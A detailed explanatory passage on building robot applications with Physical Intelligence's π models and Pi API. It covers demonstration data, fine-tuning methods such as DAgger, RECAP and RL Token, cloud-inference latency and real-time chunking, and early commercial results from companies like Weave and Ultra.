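The π0.7 paper does not show how much data a customer would save, because it has no experiment measuring how many demonstrations the model needs to get from 70% to 90% on an unfamiliar robot. The saving probably depends on how closely the customer's robot resembles the company's own. A large share of the training data comes from light, six-jointed arms with simple two-fingered grippers, so a developer with a pair of similar arms has a robot close to what the model was trained on. None of the π0.7 transfer tests involved anything like the wheel loader in the launch post. A developer with a machine that unusual would probably have to rely much more on their own recordings.

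## Uploading data and fine-tuning a model

Physical Intelligence runs the training, so most of a developer's work on the Pi API, and much of what can go wrong, involves the data. Almond, an early user, spent four days on rounds of recording, training and testing.

### What a recording contains

Physical Intelligence's launch post gives little detail on what an upload must contain, but the company's papers and free software give a good idea. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) tested the model of the same name on a robot with two six-jointed arms, simple grippers and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. A demonstration on such a robot records the camera images, the positions of the joints and grippers, and the operator's command at each moment, along with a written description of the task. The arms took 50 commands a second, so one minute contains 3,000 commands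 of 14 numbers each. This provides thousands of training examples, in each of which the model is shown one moment and has to predict the operator's next 50 commands.

The cameras have to show whatever the operator was reacting to. Someone standing beside the robot may see a gap that no camera shows, and the model then has to learn a movement without the reason for it. In a screw-driving task in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), the decisive details were visible mainly from the wrist camera on the opposite arm. The cameras also have to stay in place. The model learns how to reach for a part based on where it appears in the image, so if a camera mount slips two centimetres after recording, every reach may be slightly off. When Physical Intelligence released π0, it warned that some of the ready-trained versions might be quite sensitive to how the robot was set up.

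The *action format* defines what the numbers in each command mean. They might be joint angles or gripper positions in space, and the left arm might come first or the right. Software can catch a list of the wrong length, but it is less likely to notice that 1 means an open gripper in the uploaded data and a closed one in the model. Fine-tuning can teach the model the new convention, but some of the demonstrations are then used to reteach something it had already learned.

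*Normalisation* brings the numbers to a common scale, since a joint may turn through three radians while a gripper moves a few centimetres. A common method takes the range that covers nearly all the training data, from the 1st percentile (q₀₁) to the 99th (q₉₉), and maps it to the interval from −1 to 1:

x′ = 2(x − q₀₁)/(q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1

This goes wrong when a joint hardly moves in the demonstrations. If a wrist joint stays between 0.500 and 0.502 radians in nearly all of them but reaches 0.550 in one, x′ is 49 at that point, far outside the usual range. ecosyste.ms' *openpi* page, a copy of the instructions for the company's free software, lists such values as a cause of failed training runs and suggests adjusting the range by hand.

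### Doing the same with openpi

A developer who uses openpi, the free download, needs the same kind of recordings. In the company's own tests before the February 2025 release, 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to fine-tune π0 to a variety of tasks. For a task that takes a minute, that is 60 to 1,200 recordings, and putting everything back between attempts takes additional time.

Later projects stayed within that range. Xu and colleagues recorded 1 to 10 hours for each of four precise tasks. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its latest model at the time on a set of robot challenges proposed by Benjie Holson, and its robots solved the hardest task in three of the five categories. Most tasks took under 9 hours of data, though the company admits that the policies were often inconsistent. All these figures come from the company's staff, who know its models well, so a newcomer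 with an unfamiliar robot will probably need more. The API's latest model is supposed to need less data, but the company doesn't say how many hours.

Training also takes a lot of graphics memory. According to ecosyste.ms, running a model needs more than 8 GB, which a consumer card such as the RTX 4090 has. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, needs more than 70 GB, so it requires a data-centre card such as an 80 GB A100 or an H100. It needs this much because the computer typically stores four numbers for each of π0's 3.3 billion weights: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that control the size of the next change. At four bytes per number, these take up about 53 GB, and processing images takes more.

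*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, needs only a little over 22.5 GB, which still fits on an RTX 4090. It leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they contain about 66,000 numbers, and the computer needs gradients and averages only for those. But a correction this small cannot change the model in every way that full fine-tuning can, which may matter for a robot very different from those in the pre-training data.

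Some users will need more memory than this. RoboTwin, a research platform for two-armed robots, lists more than 46 GB for LoRA and more than 100 GB for full fine-tuning, which requires two data-centre cards.

Once the hardware is in place, the developer converts the recordings to the format of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. They write a configuration that matches the robot's cameras and joints to the model's inputs and outputs, compute the normalisation ranges, run the training and start a server that the robot can query. These steps require no research, but small incompatibilities add up. Trossen Robotics, which makes robot arms, offers a guide to using openpi with arms that were not in π0's training data, and the procedure requires three versions of LeRobot, one for recording, one for training and one for running the robot. Li guesses that only about a thousand people in China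 can really make use of tools like these.

The Pi API handles most of this work, but the developer still has to steer the robot through hundreds of demonstrations, reset the scene after each one, judge which attempts succeeded and work out why the others failed.

### Why plain imitation stalls

Physical Intelligence writes in its release post *π\*0.6* (2025) that with demonstrations alone, it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. This is because small errors compound. A skilled operator nearly always approaches a part from a sensible position, so the recordings show little else. The trained model is slightly less accurate. It might stop a centimetre too far to the left, where the cameras show a scene that appears in no demonstration. Its next movement is then likely to be worse and lead to an even less familiar scene, until the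 robot drops the part.

Even rare slips can ruin a long task. Suppose a task takes 30 action chunks, and each chunk has a 2% chance of putting the robot in a position from which it cannot recover. The robot then finishes 0.98³⁰ of its attempts, or about 55%. Another hundred flawless demonstrations may lower the 2% a little, but they don't teach the robot what to do after a slip, because they never show one.

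### Corrections while the robot runs (DAgger)

One remedy is to record the missing situations using a method called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011. Physical Intelligence uses a version in which an operator watches the robot run its current policy and decides when to step in. If the robot starts to go wrong, the operator takes over, corrects the problem and lets the robot continue. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier demonstrations and trains again. The new policy makes different mistakes, so the developer repeats the process.

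The corrections are valuable because they start from states the policy reaches, which are hard for a developer to predict. In the 30-chunk example, if the robot learns to recover from three out of four slips, the chance of an unrecovered slip falls from 2% to 0.5% per chunk, and the success rate rises from 55% to 86%.

Some companies collect corrections as part of their normal business. Ultra's warehouse robots pack real orders, and a remote team steps in when one gets stuck. These interventions also supply training data for the next model, according to Ultra's account, which Physical Intelligence (2026) published in February.

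Amin and colleagues point out, however, that taking over from the robot to correct it is disruptive, and that even expert operators don't do it consistently well. An operator can step in when the robot drops a portafilter (the handle that holds the coffee in an espresso machine), but it is hard to correct a robot that does everything properly but a little too slowly.

### Learning from successes and failures (RECAP)

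To improve further, the robot has to learn from its own attempts, including the bad ones. If it copied them all, it would learn to repeat its mistakes, so training has to separate the good movements from the bad. The outcome of an attempt is a poor guide to which movements were bad. If a robot can't lock the portafilter into the espresso machine, the mistake may have been picking up the portafilter at the wrong angle half a minute earlier.

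RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, handles this with a *value model*, a separate network that uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how many more steps the robot needs to finish. To create the training data, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For a successful attempt, the target at each moment is the number of steps left. Failed attempts get a large penalty, so the model learns to estimate that situations that tend to end in failure are very far from the goal.

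The value model can then rate each movement by how the estimate changes. Let V be minus the predicted number of remaining steps. After N more steps, the *advantage* of what the robot did is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the model predicts that 400 steps remain when a grasp starts and 330 when it ends, and the grasp takes 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If a clumsy grasp also takes 50 steps but leaves 420 to go, its advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70. The grasp gets the bad rating, long before the portafilter jams.

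The next step is to train the policy on all the demonstrations, corrections, successes and failures. A short text label marks each movement's advantage as positive or negative, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for the task. Corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the operator knew what to do. When the robot runs, the prompt always includes the positive label. π0.7's quality labels use the same principle, but people score the recordings, whereas RECAP uses the value model to rate individual movements.

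For a new task, Amin and colleagues first fine-tuned π\*0.6 on demonstrations, with every label set to positive. They then ran the robot, retrained the value model on all the data so far, and used its new ratings to retrain the policy. Starting each round from the pre-trained model kept the policy from drifting over several rounds.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding diverse laundry, the final model more than doubled the successes per hour of the version that had learned only from demonstrations of the task, and it failed about half as often. For the laundry, the researchers measured only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except diverse laundry. In the release post, Physical Intelligence claims that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. That would mean failures fell from over half of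 all attempts to under a tenth, a much larger drop than the halving reported in the paper's summary.

Most of the improvement seems to come from how RECAP uses the data, since two older reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same recordings of T-shirts and shorts improved little, if at all, on the starting policy.

RECAP can also fix a specific recurring mistake. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time.

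For a small company, though, the amount of robot time is daunting. Folding T-shirts and shorts took 300 attempts per round, spread over four robots, and two rounds raised output by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Output fell after the first round and had doubled after the second. If every attempt had used the ten minutes the test allowed, one round would have taken 160 hours of robot time. People also had to reset the scene and judge the results.

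### RL Token

Often, most of a robot's difficulty with a task occurs in just a few seconds. For example, it may pick up a screwdriver easily but fail to get the tip into the screw. RL Token, which the company presented in March 2026, trains the robot only on this *critical phase* and leaves the large model unchanged while the robot practises.

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned π0.6 on demonstrations of the task. At the same time, they trained a small network to compress the model's internal description of the scene into a single vector, the RL token. A second network had to reconstruct the full description from that vector, so the token had to preserve most of the information. They then froze the model and both networks and ran the robot on the task.

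The ordinary model handles the easy part of the task. At the critical phase, a person hands control to a small network called the *actor*. It receives the RL token, the robot's position and the next ten commands that π0.6 proposes, which cover a fifth of a second of movement. It then outputs an adjusted version of those commands. When the attempt ends, the person marks it as a success or a failure.

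A second small network, the *critic*, learns from these marks to predict how well a given movement will turn out. A success counts for less the longer it takes. If its value shrank by 1% per step, for instance, success after 66 steps would be worth 0.52 and success after 228 steps only 0.10. This rewards the robot for getting faster, which imitating human operators does not do.

The actor's training minimises

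−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Here Q is the critic's rating of the adjusted movement a in situation x, and ã is the movement π0.6 proposed. The first term rewards movements the critic rates highly. The second penalises the actor for deviating from the proposal, and β sets how strongly. Without the penalty, the actor would have to search among all possible movements, and removing it reduced performance more than removing any other component. To keep the actor from merely copying the proposal, the researchers sometimes replaced the proposal with zeros during training.

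The actor and critic are small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot. Depending on the task, training took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data.

In the critical phase, the success rate for the screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. Xu and colleagues also tested two tasks from start to finish, where earlier errors also count. Success rates were lower, but RL Token improved them by 40% for the screw and 60% for fastening a zip tie. It is unclear from the text whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

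The clearest result is for plugging in an Ethernet cable. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports the median length of the insertion in time steps. At 50 steps a second, the medians are 4.6 seconds for the original model, 2.9 for human operators and 1.3 after training. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration. The original model tended to touch the port, retreat and try again, while the trained robot pushed the plug straight in and, if it caught, wiggled it, a motion that appeared in none of the demonstrations. With training on corrections alone, the robot reached a similar success rate on this task but remained much slower.

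The company says this took two hours and used 15 minutes of robot data. Those figures do not include the hours of demonstrations that prepared π0.6 for the task. A person also has to stay with the robot to hand over control and mark the results. Developers can try the method without Physical Intelligence by using RLinf's *RL Token*, an open-source version that includes an example of a Franka arm inserting a peg into a hole.

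### What the API is known to offer

Physical Intelligence's launch post describes only demonstrations and fine-tuning. A developer may still be able to use corrections, because they contain the same kinds of data as demonstrations, namely images, positions and commands. If the service accepts such recordings, ordinary fine-tuning on them amounts to DAgger. The developer would have to build the controls for taking over the robot mid-task.

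RECAP and RL Token would need more from the provider. For RECAP, the service would have to train a value model and accept failed attempts along with their outcomes. For RL Token, the developer's small networks would need the model's internal vectors many times a minute, and the gateway as described returns only movements. Physical Intelligence invented both methods and could add them. Li reports that Dexmal's competing service offers corrections and RECAP as well as demonstrations. API customers may already get some of the benefit indirectly if their model is π0.7 or a successor, since π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of the π\*0.6 specialists.

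Physical Intelligence can also include a customer's data in pre-training, which customers can't do themselves. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, compared two versions of π0.6 fine-tuned for the job. The version whose pre-training had also included Weave's data had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps per load and needed 50% fewer interventions. This gives customers a reason to let Physical Intelligence reuse their data, if the terms are acceptable.

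### An illustration: placing a bracket

In an invented example, a robot has to take metal brackets from a tray and set them in a holder. The developer uploads 200 demonstrations of about 15 seconds each, 50 minutes in all, and fine-tunes a model on them. The robot then succeeds in 36 of 50 test attempts. The developer watches the 14 failures and sorts them.

| What went wrong | Failures | What the 200 demonstrations contain | What to record next |
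|---|---|---|---|
| The bracket lay at a steep angle in the tray, the robot gripped its edge, and it landed in the holder twisted | 9 | 12 steeply angled brackets | 60 demonstrations with steep angles, spread over the whole tray |
| The bracket caught on the rim of the holder and the robot kept pushing | 3 | No bracket caught on the rim | 30 recoveries: lift, realign, lower again |
| Two brackets stuck together | 2 | No stuck brackets | 10 demonstrations of putting the extra one back |

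Recording another 100 demonstrations of the same kind would have been a poor use of an afternoon, because only about six would have shown a steeply angled bracket and none would have shown a recovery.

Recordings of recoveries should start once the bracket is already stuck. If a recording shows the operator deliberately jamming the bracket against the rim, the model may learn to jam it too. Better still, the operator can let the robot run and take over when it jams the bracket, so that the recordings show the kinds of jams this policy causes. The developer trains on the new recordings together with the original 200 so that the model does not get worse at the easy brackets.

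The next test should use the same 50 starting positions, and the developer should count each type of failure separately. The overall rate is imprecise because, with 50 attempts, a true success rate of 72% could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 60% to 84%. A drop from nine twisted brackets to one is much more convincing evidence of improvement.

If the brackets still catch on the rim, the developer should look at the camera images before recording more demonstrations. If the gripper hides the rim as the bracket reaches it, more demonstrations will probably not help. The developer then has to move the camera, and the old recordings will no longer match its view. If the rim is clearly visible and the robot still misses by a millimetre, the problem is precision, which Physical Intelligence built RL Token to address.

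## Running a robot from a model in the cloud

Once a developer has fine-tuned a model through the Pi API, the robot has to keep requesting action chunks from it, often two or more a second. Each request goes over the internet to a computer that may be on another continent. An extra fifth of a second, which a chatbot user would hardly notice, is long enough for a robot arm to move ten centimetres.

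### The path of one request

The robot's computer takes the latest image from each camera and reads the joint angles. It shrinks the images to the size the model expects, then sends them to the server with the joint angles and the instruction. The server computes an action chunk and returns it. A *local controller*, a program on the robot's computer, then passes the movements in the chunk to the motors one by one.

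Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) gives typical delays for two of its robots, both running π0.5 on a separate computer:

| Source of delay | Mobile robot | Stationary robot |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the chunk | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Network | 21 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Resizing images | 11 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Everything else | 9.7 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Total | 139 ms | 108 ms |

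Computing time depends on the model and the hardware. Ai and colleagues got it down to 38 ms for a minimal version of π0.7 on an H100, but adding video memory and subgoal images can raise it to 127 ms.

The network figures come from a wired local connection, so an API customer should expect longer delays. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip between a robot in Tokyo and a server in California would take at least 80 ms. Putting the server near the robot shortens the delay. The cloud company Modal (2026) did this for Physical Intelligence's own test robots and reports an added network delay of only 10 to 15 ms. Modal is describing its own product, but the figure is plausible for robots close to a data centre.

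Modal also had to change how the data travels. Under TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, a lost packet delays everything sent after it until the packet is resent. Modal and Physical Intelligence therefore built a persistent two-way channel on QUIC, a newer protocol that reduces these delays.

Images make up most of each request. Three uncompressed colour images of 640 by 480 pixels come to about 22 megabits, which would take 0.22 seconds to upload at 100 megabits a second. Compression shortens the upload but can remove details the model needs. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, tested the effect of compression on a two-armed robot running π0.5. Lossless video from its three cameras took about 100 megabits a second. Stronger compression cut that to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, but the robot succeeded less often.

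Robots that share a graphics card may also have to wait for one another. In the same study, an A100 computed one π0.5 chunk in 63 ms but needed 158 ms to compute four together.

### Pauses and jerks

The simplest way to handle the delay is for the robot to stop and wait. Physical Intelligence did this with π0 and, at first, with π0.5. After each half-second of movement, the robot stood still until the next chunk arrived. With a wait of about 90 ms, the robot stands still 15% of the time. Another 200 ms of delay raises that to 37%.

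The pauses also make the robot less accurate. It stops twice a second, but the demonstrations had no such pauses, so the model has to resume from a standstill in positions where the arm had always been moving. Objects such as a swinging sleeve also keep moving while the arm is stopped.

An obvious improvement is to request the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. In the earlier cup example, the current chunk may move the arm past the cup on the left, and the next one may move it past on the right. By the time the new chunk arrives, the arm is already on the left, so the controller commands it to jump to the right. Averaging the two chunks would steer the arm into the cup. When Physical Intelligence tried averaging with an extra 100 ms of delay, the arms shook so badly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

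### Real-time chunking

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents *real-time chunking* (RTC), a method adapted from the way image generators fill in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest.

Suppose the delay is 200 ms and the robot takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out ten more commands from the current chunk before the next chunk arrives. RTC keeps these ten fixed as the start of the new chunk, and the model fills in the other 40 so that they continue smoothly from the first ten.

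The current chunk usually also contains later movements. If the robot requests a new chunk after 25 movements, 25 are left. It is certain to carry out the first ten, so they get a weight of 1. The other 15 can still change in response to the new images, so RTC uses them only as a guide, with weights that fall from 0.85 to almost zero. The last 25 movements of the new chunk are new. Without the gradually falling weights, the new chunk sometimes still switched to a different route.

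RTC applies these weights during flow matching. At each step the model has a partly finished chunk x and a direction v, from which it can estimate the finished chunk:

Â = x + (1−τ)v

RTC compares this estimate with the remaining movements of the current chunk, Y, and corrects the direction:

v′ = v + g·Jᵀ W(Y − Â)

W contains the weights, and J describes how the estimate changes when x changes. The strength of the correction is set by g, which Black and colleagues capped because the method was unstable without a limit. RTC needs no retraining, so it works with any existing flow-matching model.

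### How much delay a robot can tolerate

Let H be the number of movements in a chunk, d the delay measured in movements, and s the number of movements the robot carries out between one request and the next. If the robot waits for each answer before sending the next request, s must be at least d. When a request goes out, H − s movements are left in the current chunk, and they have to last until the answer arrives. Continuous motion therefore requires

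d ≤ s ≤ H − d

For a chunk of 50 movements at 50 a second, this gives:

| Delay | Movements used up (d) | Possible values of s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 5 | 5 to 45 |
| 200 ms | 10 | 10 to 40 |
| 400 ms | 20 | 20 to 30 |
| 500 ms | 25 | 25 only |
| 520 ms | 26 | None |

A steady delay above 500 ms therefore makes the robot pause, even if the chunks match well. An arm that takes 20 commands a second could keep moving with a delay of up to 1.25 seconds, because its 50 movements last 2.5 seconds.

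A single late answer is less serious. With s = 10, the robot still has 40 movements left when it sends a request, enough for 800 ms, but it has to send five requests a second instead of two. RTC uses the longest delay among recent requests as its estimate for the next one. If an answer takes longer than that, the new chunk may no longer match the robot's position, and the arm can jerk.

The robot reacts late even when it moves without pauses. With a delay of 200 ms and s = 10, if a shirt slips just after the cameras take an image, the slip will not appear in a request for another 200 ms, and the response takes 200 ms more.

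Black and colleagues tested RTC with π0.5 on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable and making a bed. The robots attempted each task ten times in each condition, with either the normal delay or an extra 100 or 200 ms. The 480 attempts took 28 hours. The researchers measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. With RTC, throughput did not fall even when the total delay exceeded 300 ms, whereas robots that stopped and waited got steadily slower as the delay grew. RTC also seemed to reduce mistakes, since the robots usually made progress sooner even after subtracting the waiting time. RTC's advantage in final score was large for lighting the candle, the only task the robot could not retry.

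The results are encouraging for cloud control, but they come from the company that sells it. The researchers also added fixed delays, whereas internet delays vary from one request to the next.

In an outside test, Pohland and colleagues at Microsoft and Berkeley fine-tuned π0.5 to pass a tape from one inexpensive arm to another and put it in a box, with RTC switched on. The robot succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts when an A100 computed the chunks in about 60 ms. It succeeded equally often with a Jetson Thor, an Nvidia computer for robots, which took 144 ms. With an older Jetson Orin, which took 440 ms, success fell to 30%. The robot kept running out of movements, so it repeatedly stopped and started. For an arm that takes 50 commands a second, a delay of 440 ms leaves very little room for variation in timing.

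They also report that a small, variable network delay, averaging 10 ms each way, reduced success from 80% to 70%. If they made 20 attempts here too, the difference is two attempts, which could easily be chance.

### Building the delay into training

RTC compensates for delay, but computing its corrections also adds some, raising π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 ms. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved that work into training.

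For each training example, they draw a random delay d. The model receives the first d movements of the demonstrated chunk without noise and learns to generate only the rest. On the robot, the movements it is already certain to make replace the demonstrated ones, and no correction is needed.

Physical Intelligence added this ability to π0.6 while fine-tuning it to make espresso and assemble boxes. The new version did about as well as the original RTC, with an average delay of 108 ms instead of 135 ms on a remote H100. In simulation, it performed better than the original when delays were long. π0.7 uses the same method.

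The training covered delays of up to ten movements, or 200 ms at 50 movements a second. A customer whose robot usually waits 250 ms would need a model trained on longer delays, which the provider can train only if it knows what delay to expect. This version also drops the gradual weights for later movements, though *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores a form of them during training.

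### When the connection fails

Most of the applications in Physical Intelligence's launch post ran on cloud inference through the API, and some had network trouble.

A robot can keep moving through a short interruption by using the rest of its current action chunk. Suppose the delay is 120 ms and the robot sends a request every 25 movements. If the connection fails just after a new chunk arrives, the robot has 44 movements left, which last 880 ms, but if it fails just before the next chunk is due, the remaining movements last only 380 ms.

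Using up those movements is sometimes unwise, because by the end of the chunk the robot is acting on images that are a second old. That may be fine for putting a plate on an empty table, but not when a person is reaching across it. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) lists the safeguards a robot needs on board. The robot should treat the connection as lost if regular signals from the server stop, notice when an answer is late, and refuse movements that are too old. It also needs a simple controller that can take over.

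What that controller should do depends on the machine and the task. An arm above a table can usually slow down and hold its position. A robot balancing on two legs can't just freeze, and if a robot stops moving while pouring from a kettle, the water will keep flowing. A driverless loader has to brake. Developers have to choose a safe response for each stage of a job and should test it by disconnecting the network while the robot works. When the connection returns, the controller should discard late answers and request a new chunk based on fresh images.

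### Running the model locally

A local model avoids most of these problems. With openpi, a single consumer graphics card beside the robot can run π0 or π0.5, and Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* explains how to run π0.5 on a computer small enough for the robot to carry. In the tape test, the Thor did as well as the A100. Modal writes that Physical Intelligence has normally downloaded models to graphics cards attached to its robots, and calls this setup reliable and easy to debug. Some customers will also prefer to keep camera images on site for confidentiality.

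Other companies have designed models to run on the robot's own hardware. Google has compressed its cloud-based Gemini Robotics model to do this, and in tests the compressed version folded origami and prepared salads, according to Maginative's *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model*. The humanoid maker Figure also runs its Helix model entirely on the robot.

In December 2026 Multiverse Computing, which specialises in compressing AI models, released two smaller versions of π0.5 under the name Ash. Both are about 60% smaller than the original, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026). Barlark, an AI-written news site, gives more details in *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026). Multiverse targeted the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small board with 8 GB of memory, on which the original π0.5 ran out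 of memory at full precision. The Ash models need about 2.9 GB and compute roughly four chunks a second, using about 5 joules per chunk, or about 20 watts. At about 250 ms per chunk, RTC could in principle keep an arm moving continuously.

The scores need some untangling:

| Simulated benchmark | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces | Original π0.5 | 20.5% |
| MolmoSpaces | Full-size π0.5 with extra training | 29.9% |
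| MolmoSpaces | Ash-Droid | 30.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Original π0.5 | 53.7% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Compressed and retrained to repair the damage | 53.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Ash-Libero, also fine-tuned on task variations | 58.1% |

Ash beats the original mainly because of the extra training. The compression itself barely lowered the success rate, which is the more useful finding for anyone with a small robot. Multiverse ran all the tests itself in simulation and used benchmark results to choose which versions to release, which may have inflated the scores. It says the next step is a comparison on a physical robot.

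Multiverse could do this only because π0.5 is free to download, so nobody outside Physical Intelligence can compress π0.7 in the same way.

### The case for the cloud

Cloud computers can run models that would be far too slow on a robot. π0.7 with its subgoal images uses five H100s. DreamZero is a 14-billion-parameter *world action model*, a robot model that learns from video how scenes change and uses this to choose actions. When Pohland and colleagues tested it, each calculation took 6.2 seconds on an A100 and 19.3 seconds on a Jetson Thor. Chiam and colleagues report that it needs two of Nvidia's much faster GB200s to reach about seven calculations a second. If larger robot models turn out to be much better, as happened with language models, onboard computers will have trouble running them fast enough.

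Power and heat matter as well. A current data-centre card draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, the card would take over an hour to empty the battery, though they write that it would take minutes. Either way, the battery would run out long before the end of a working shift.

Running the model off the robot saves a lot of battery power, even when the onboard computer it replaces is small. Pohland and colleagues studied the Stretch 3, a mobile robot with one arm and a 216 watt-hour battery. Its motors and sensors draw 30 watts, and a small computer that only transmits data adds 6, so it could run for six hours. An onboard Thor could drain the battery up to 160% faster, cutting that to little more than two hours. The saving matters much less for an arm bolted to a factory floor, which has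 mains power and room for a graphics card beside it.

A factory can also put a server in its own building. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that powerful server cards connected by Wi-Fi responded up to about three times as fast as a Thor on the robot. Several robots can share one card. An A100 serving four robots takes 158 ms per chunk, slightly more than the 144 ms a Thor takes for one robot.

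Researchers are also trying to split the model between the robot and the cloud. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) keeps the image encoder and the part that generates movements near the robot and puts only the large backbone on a remote server. With one second of added delay, a robot arm still put a toy bear in a box in eight of ten attempts, and in seven of ten when the researchers moved the target during the reach. A provider could offer this only if it let customers run part of its model themselves.

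An API customer could more easily copy the method in *VLA-ULAP* (2026), which adds a very small model on the robot to predict movements between calls to the large one. In simulation, this cut calls by 45 to 77% while keeping at least 95% of the original success rate. The small model doesn't need access to the large model's inner workings, so it should also work with a gateway that returns only movements.

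## What early users have achieved

Nearly every published number on π models in commercial use comes from Weave and Ultra, two companies that worked closely with Physical Intelligence. The launch post gives no success rates for these partners or for the companies that used the Pi API on their own. Two of the API users, Chef Robotics and Formic, have described their robots elsewhere without mentioning the API.

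The close partners are Actor, AgRobotics, CloudChef, an unnamed dairy business, Ultra and Weave. The API users include Almond, Chef Robotics, Formic and Yondu, and their results are the better guide for a developer on the waitlist.

### A wheel loader in Utah

Actor automates heavy machinery. Its wheel loader scoops loose material into a dump truck, and Physical Intelligence describes this as a real commercial deployment with no operator inside the machine. Of the published cases, this one uses a π model on the machine least like those it was trained on. The loader has a bucket and wheels, while Physical Intelligence's own robots have arms and grippers. The pile also changes shape with every scoop.

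The evidence is a video at double speed. The cab is empty, but the description doesn't mention whether someone was operating the machine by remote control or standing nearby with a stop button. Physical Intelligence also gives no figures for truckloads per hour, spilled material or human interventions, so a quarry manager can't compare the system's performance with a human driver's. It doesn't give the amount of training data either, so another maker of heavy machinery can't estimate how much recording a similar project would take.

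### Laundry and online orders

The February 2026 figures are more useful. Weave and Ultra each wrote a section of Physical Intelligence's essay from that month, describing robots that served paying customers.

Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, which RoboHorizon identifies as Sea Breeze Cleaners. When a fold goes wrong, a remote specialist takes over until the garment looks presentable. Weave fine-tuned both π0.5 and π0.6 for the job and found that π0.6 worked without help for a much larger share of the time. The chart comparing the two models has no printed values. RoboHorizon cites Sergey Levine for a figure of 92% for π0.6, but there is no matching figure for π0.5.

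The 92% also depends on what was in the laundry. Weave's Isaac 0 robot folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs short remote corrections for trousers and pillowcases, according to Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* (2026), an article written with AI assistance. A load of T-shirts would therefore give a higher autonomy rate than a load of trousers, and Weave did not publish the mix. Its newer home robot, Isaac 1, also relies on a person to take over remotely when the AI gets stuck, according to The Rundown Robotics' *This $8K robot can do your laundry*.

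Ultra's robots pack online orders. The items, soft packaging and surrounding machinery differ from one customer to the next. Ultra reported a higher success rate with π0.6 than with π0.5. Its chart's axis starts at 85%, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The success rate with π0.5 was evidently already above 85%.

Ultra's staff also noticed that π0.6 followed instructions better, so they could split a job into small steps and rearrange them to suit each customer's workflow. In unusual situations, the model tried a wider range of recoveries and stuck with the one it picked. These are impressions, but they come from people who watch the robots all day.

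The reported rate of 165 items an hour is about one every 22 seconds. Ultra did not publish a human packer's rate at the same station. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but notes that a robot working 20 hours a day can make up for being slow.

Ultra's section includes an uncut video of π0.6 packing orders for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". Most robot demonstrations are short and heavily edited, so Rivière and Denain considered even a one-hour uncut video by the humanoid maker Figure worth noting. A full shift is much harder to fake or get through by luck than a short clip. However, the video shows only one shift, which the two companies selected.

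### What 96.4% autonomy means

Ultra doesn't define autonomy. Weave's chart, in the same essay, defines it as a percentage of total time. If Ultra counted the same way and the shift lasted eight hours, people helped the robot for

480 minutes × 0.036 ≈ 17 minutes

By the same calculation, Weave's 92% would mean 38 minutes.

Ultra may instead have counted items. At 165 an hour, a robot packs 1,320 items in eight hours, and 3.6% of them is about 48. The human work then depends on how long each problem takes to fix:

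| What the 3.6% refers to | Human help in eight hours |
|---|---|
| Working time | 17 minutes |
| Items, with 10 seconds of help each | 8 minutes |
| Items, with one minute of help each | 48 minutes |

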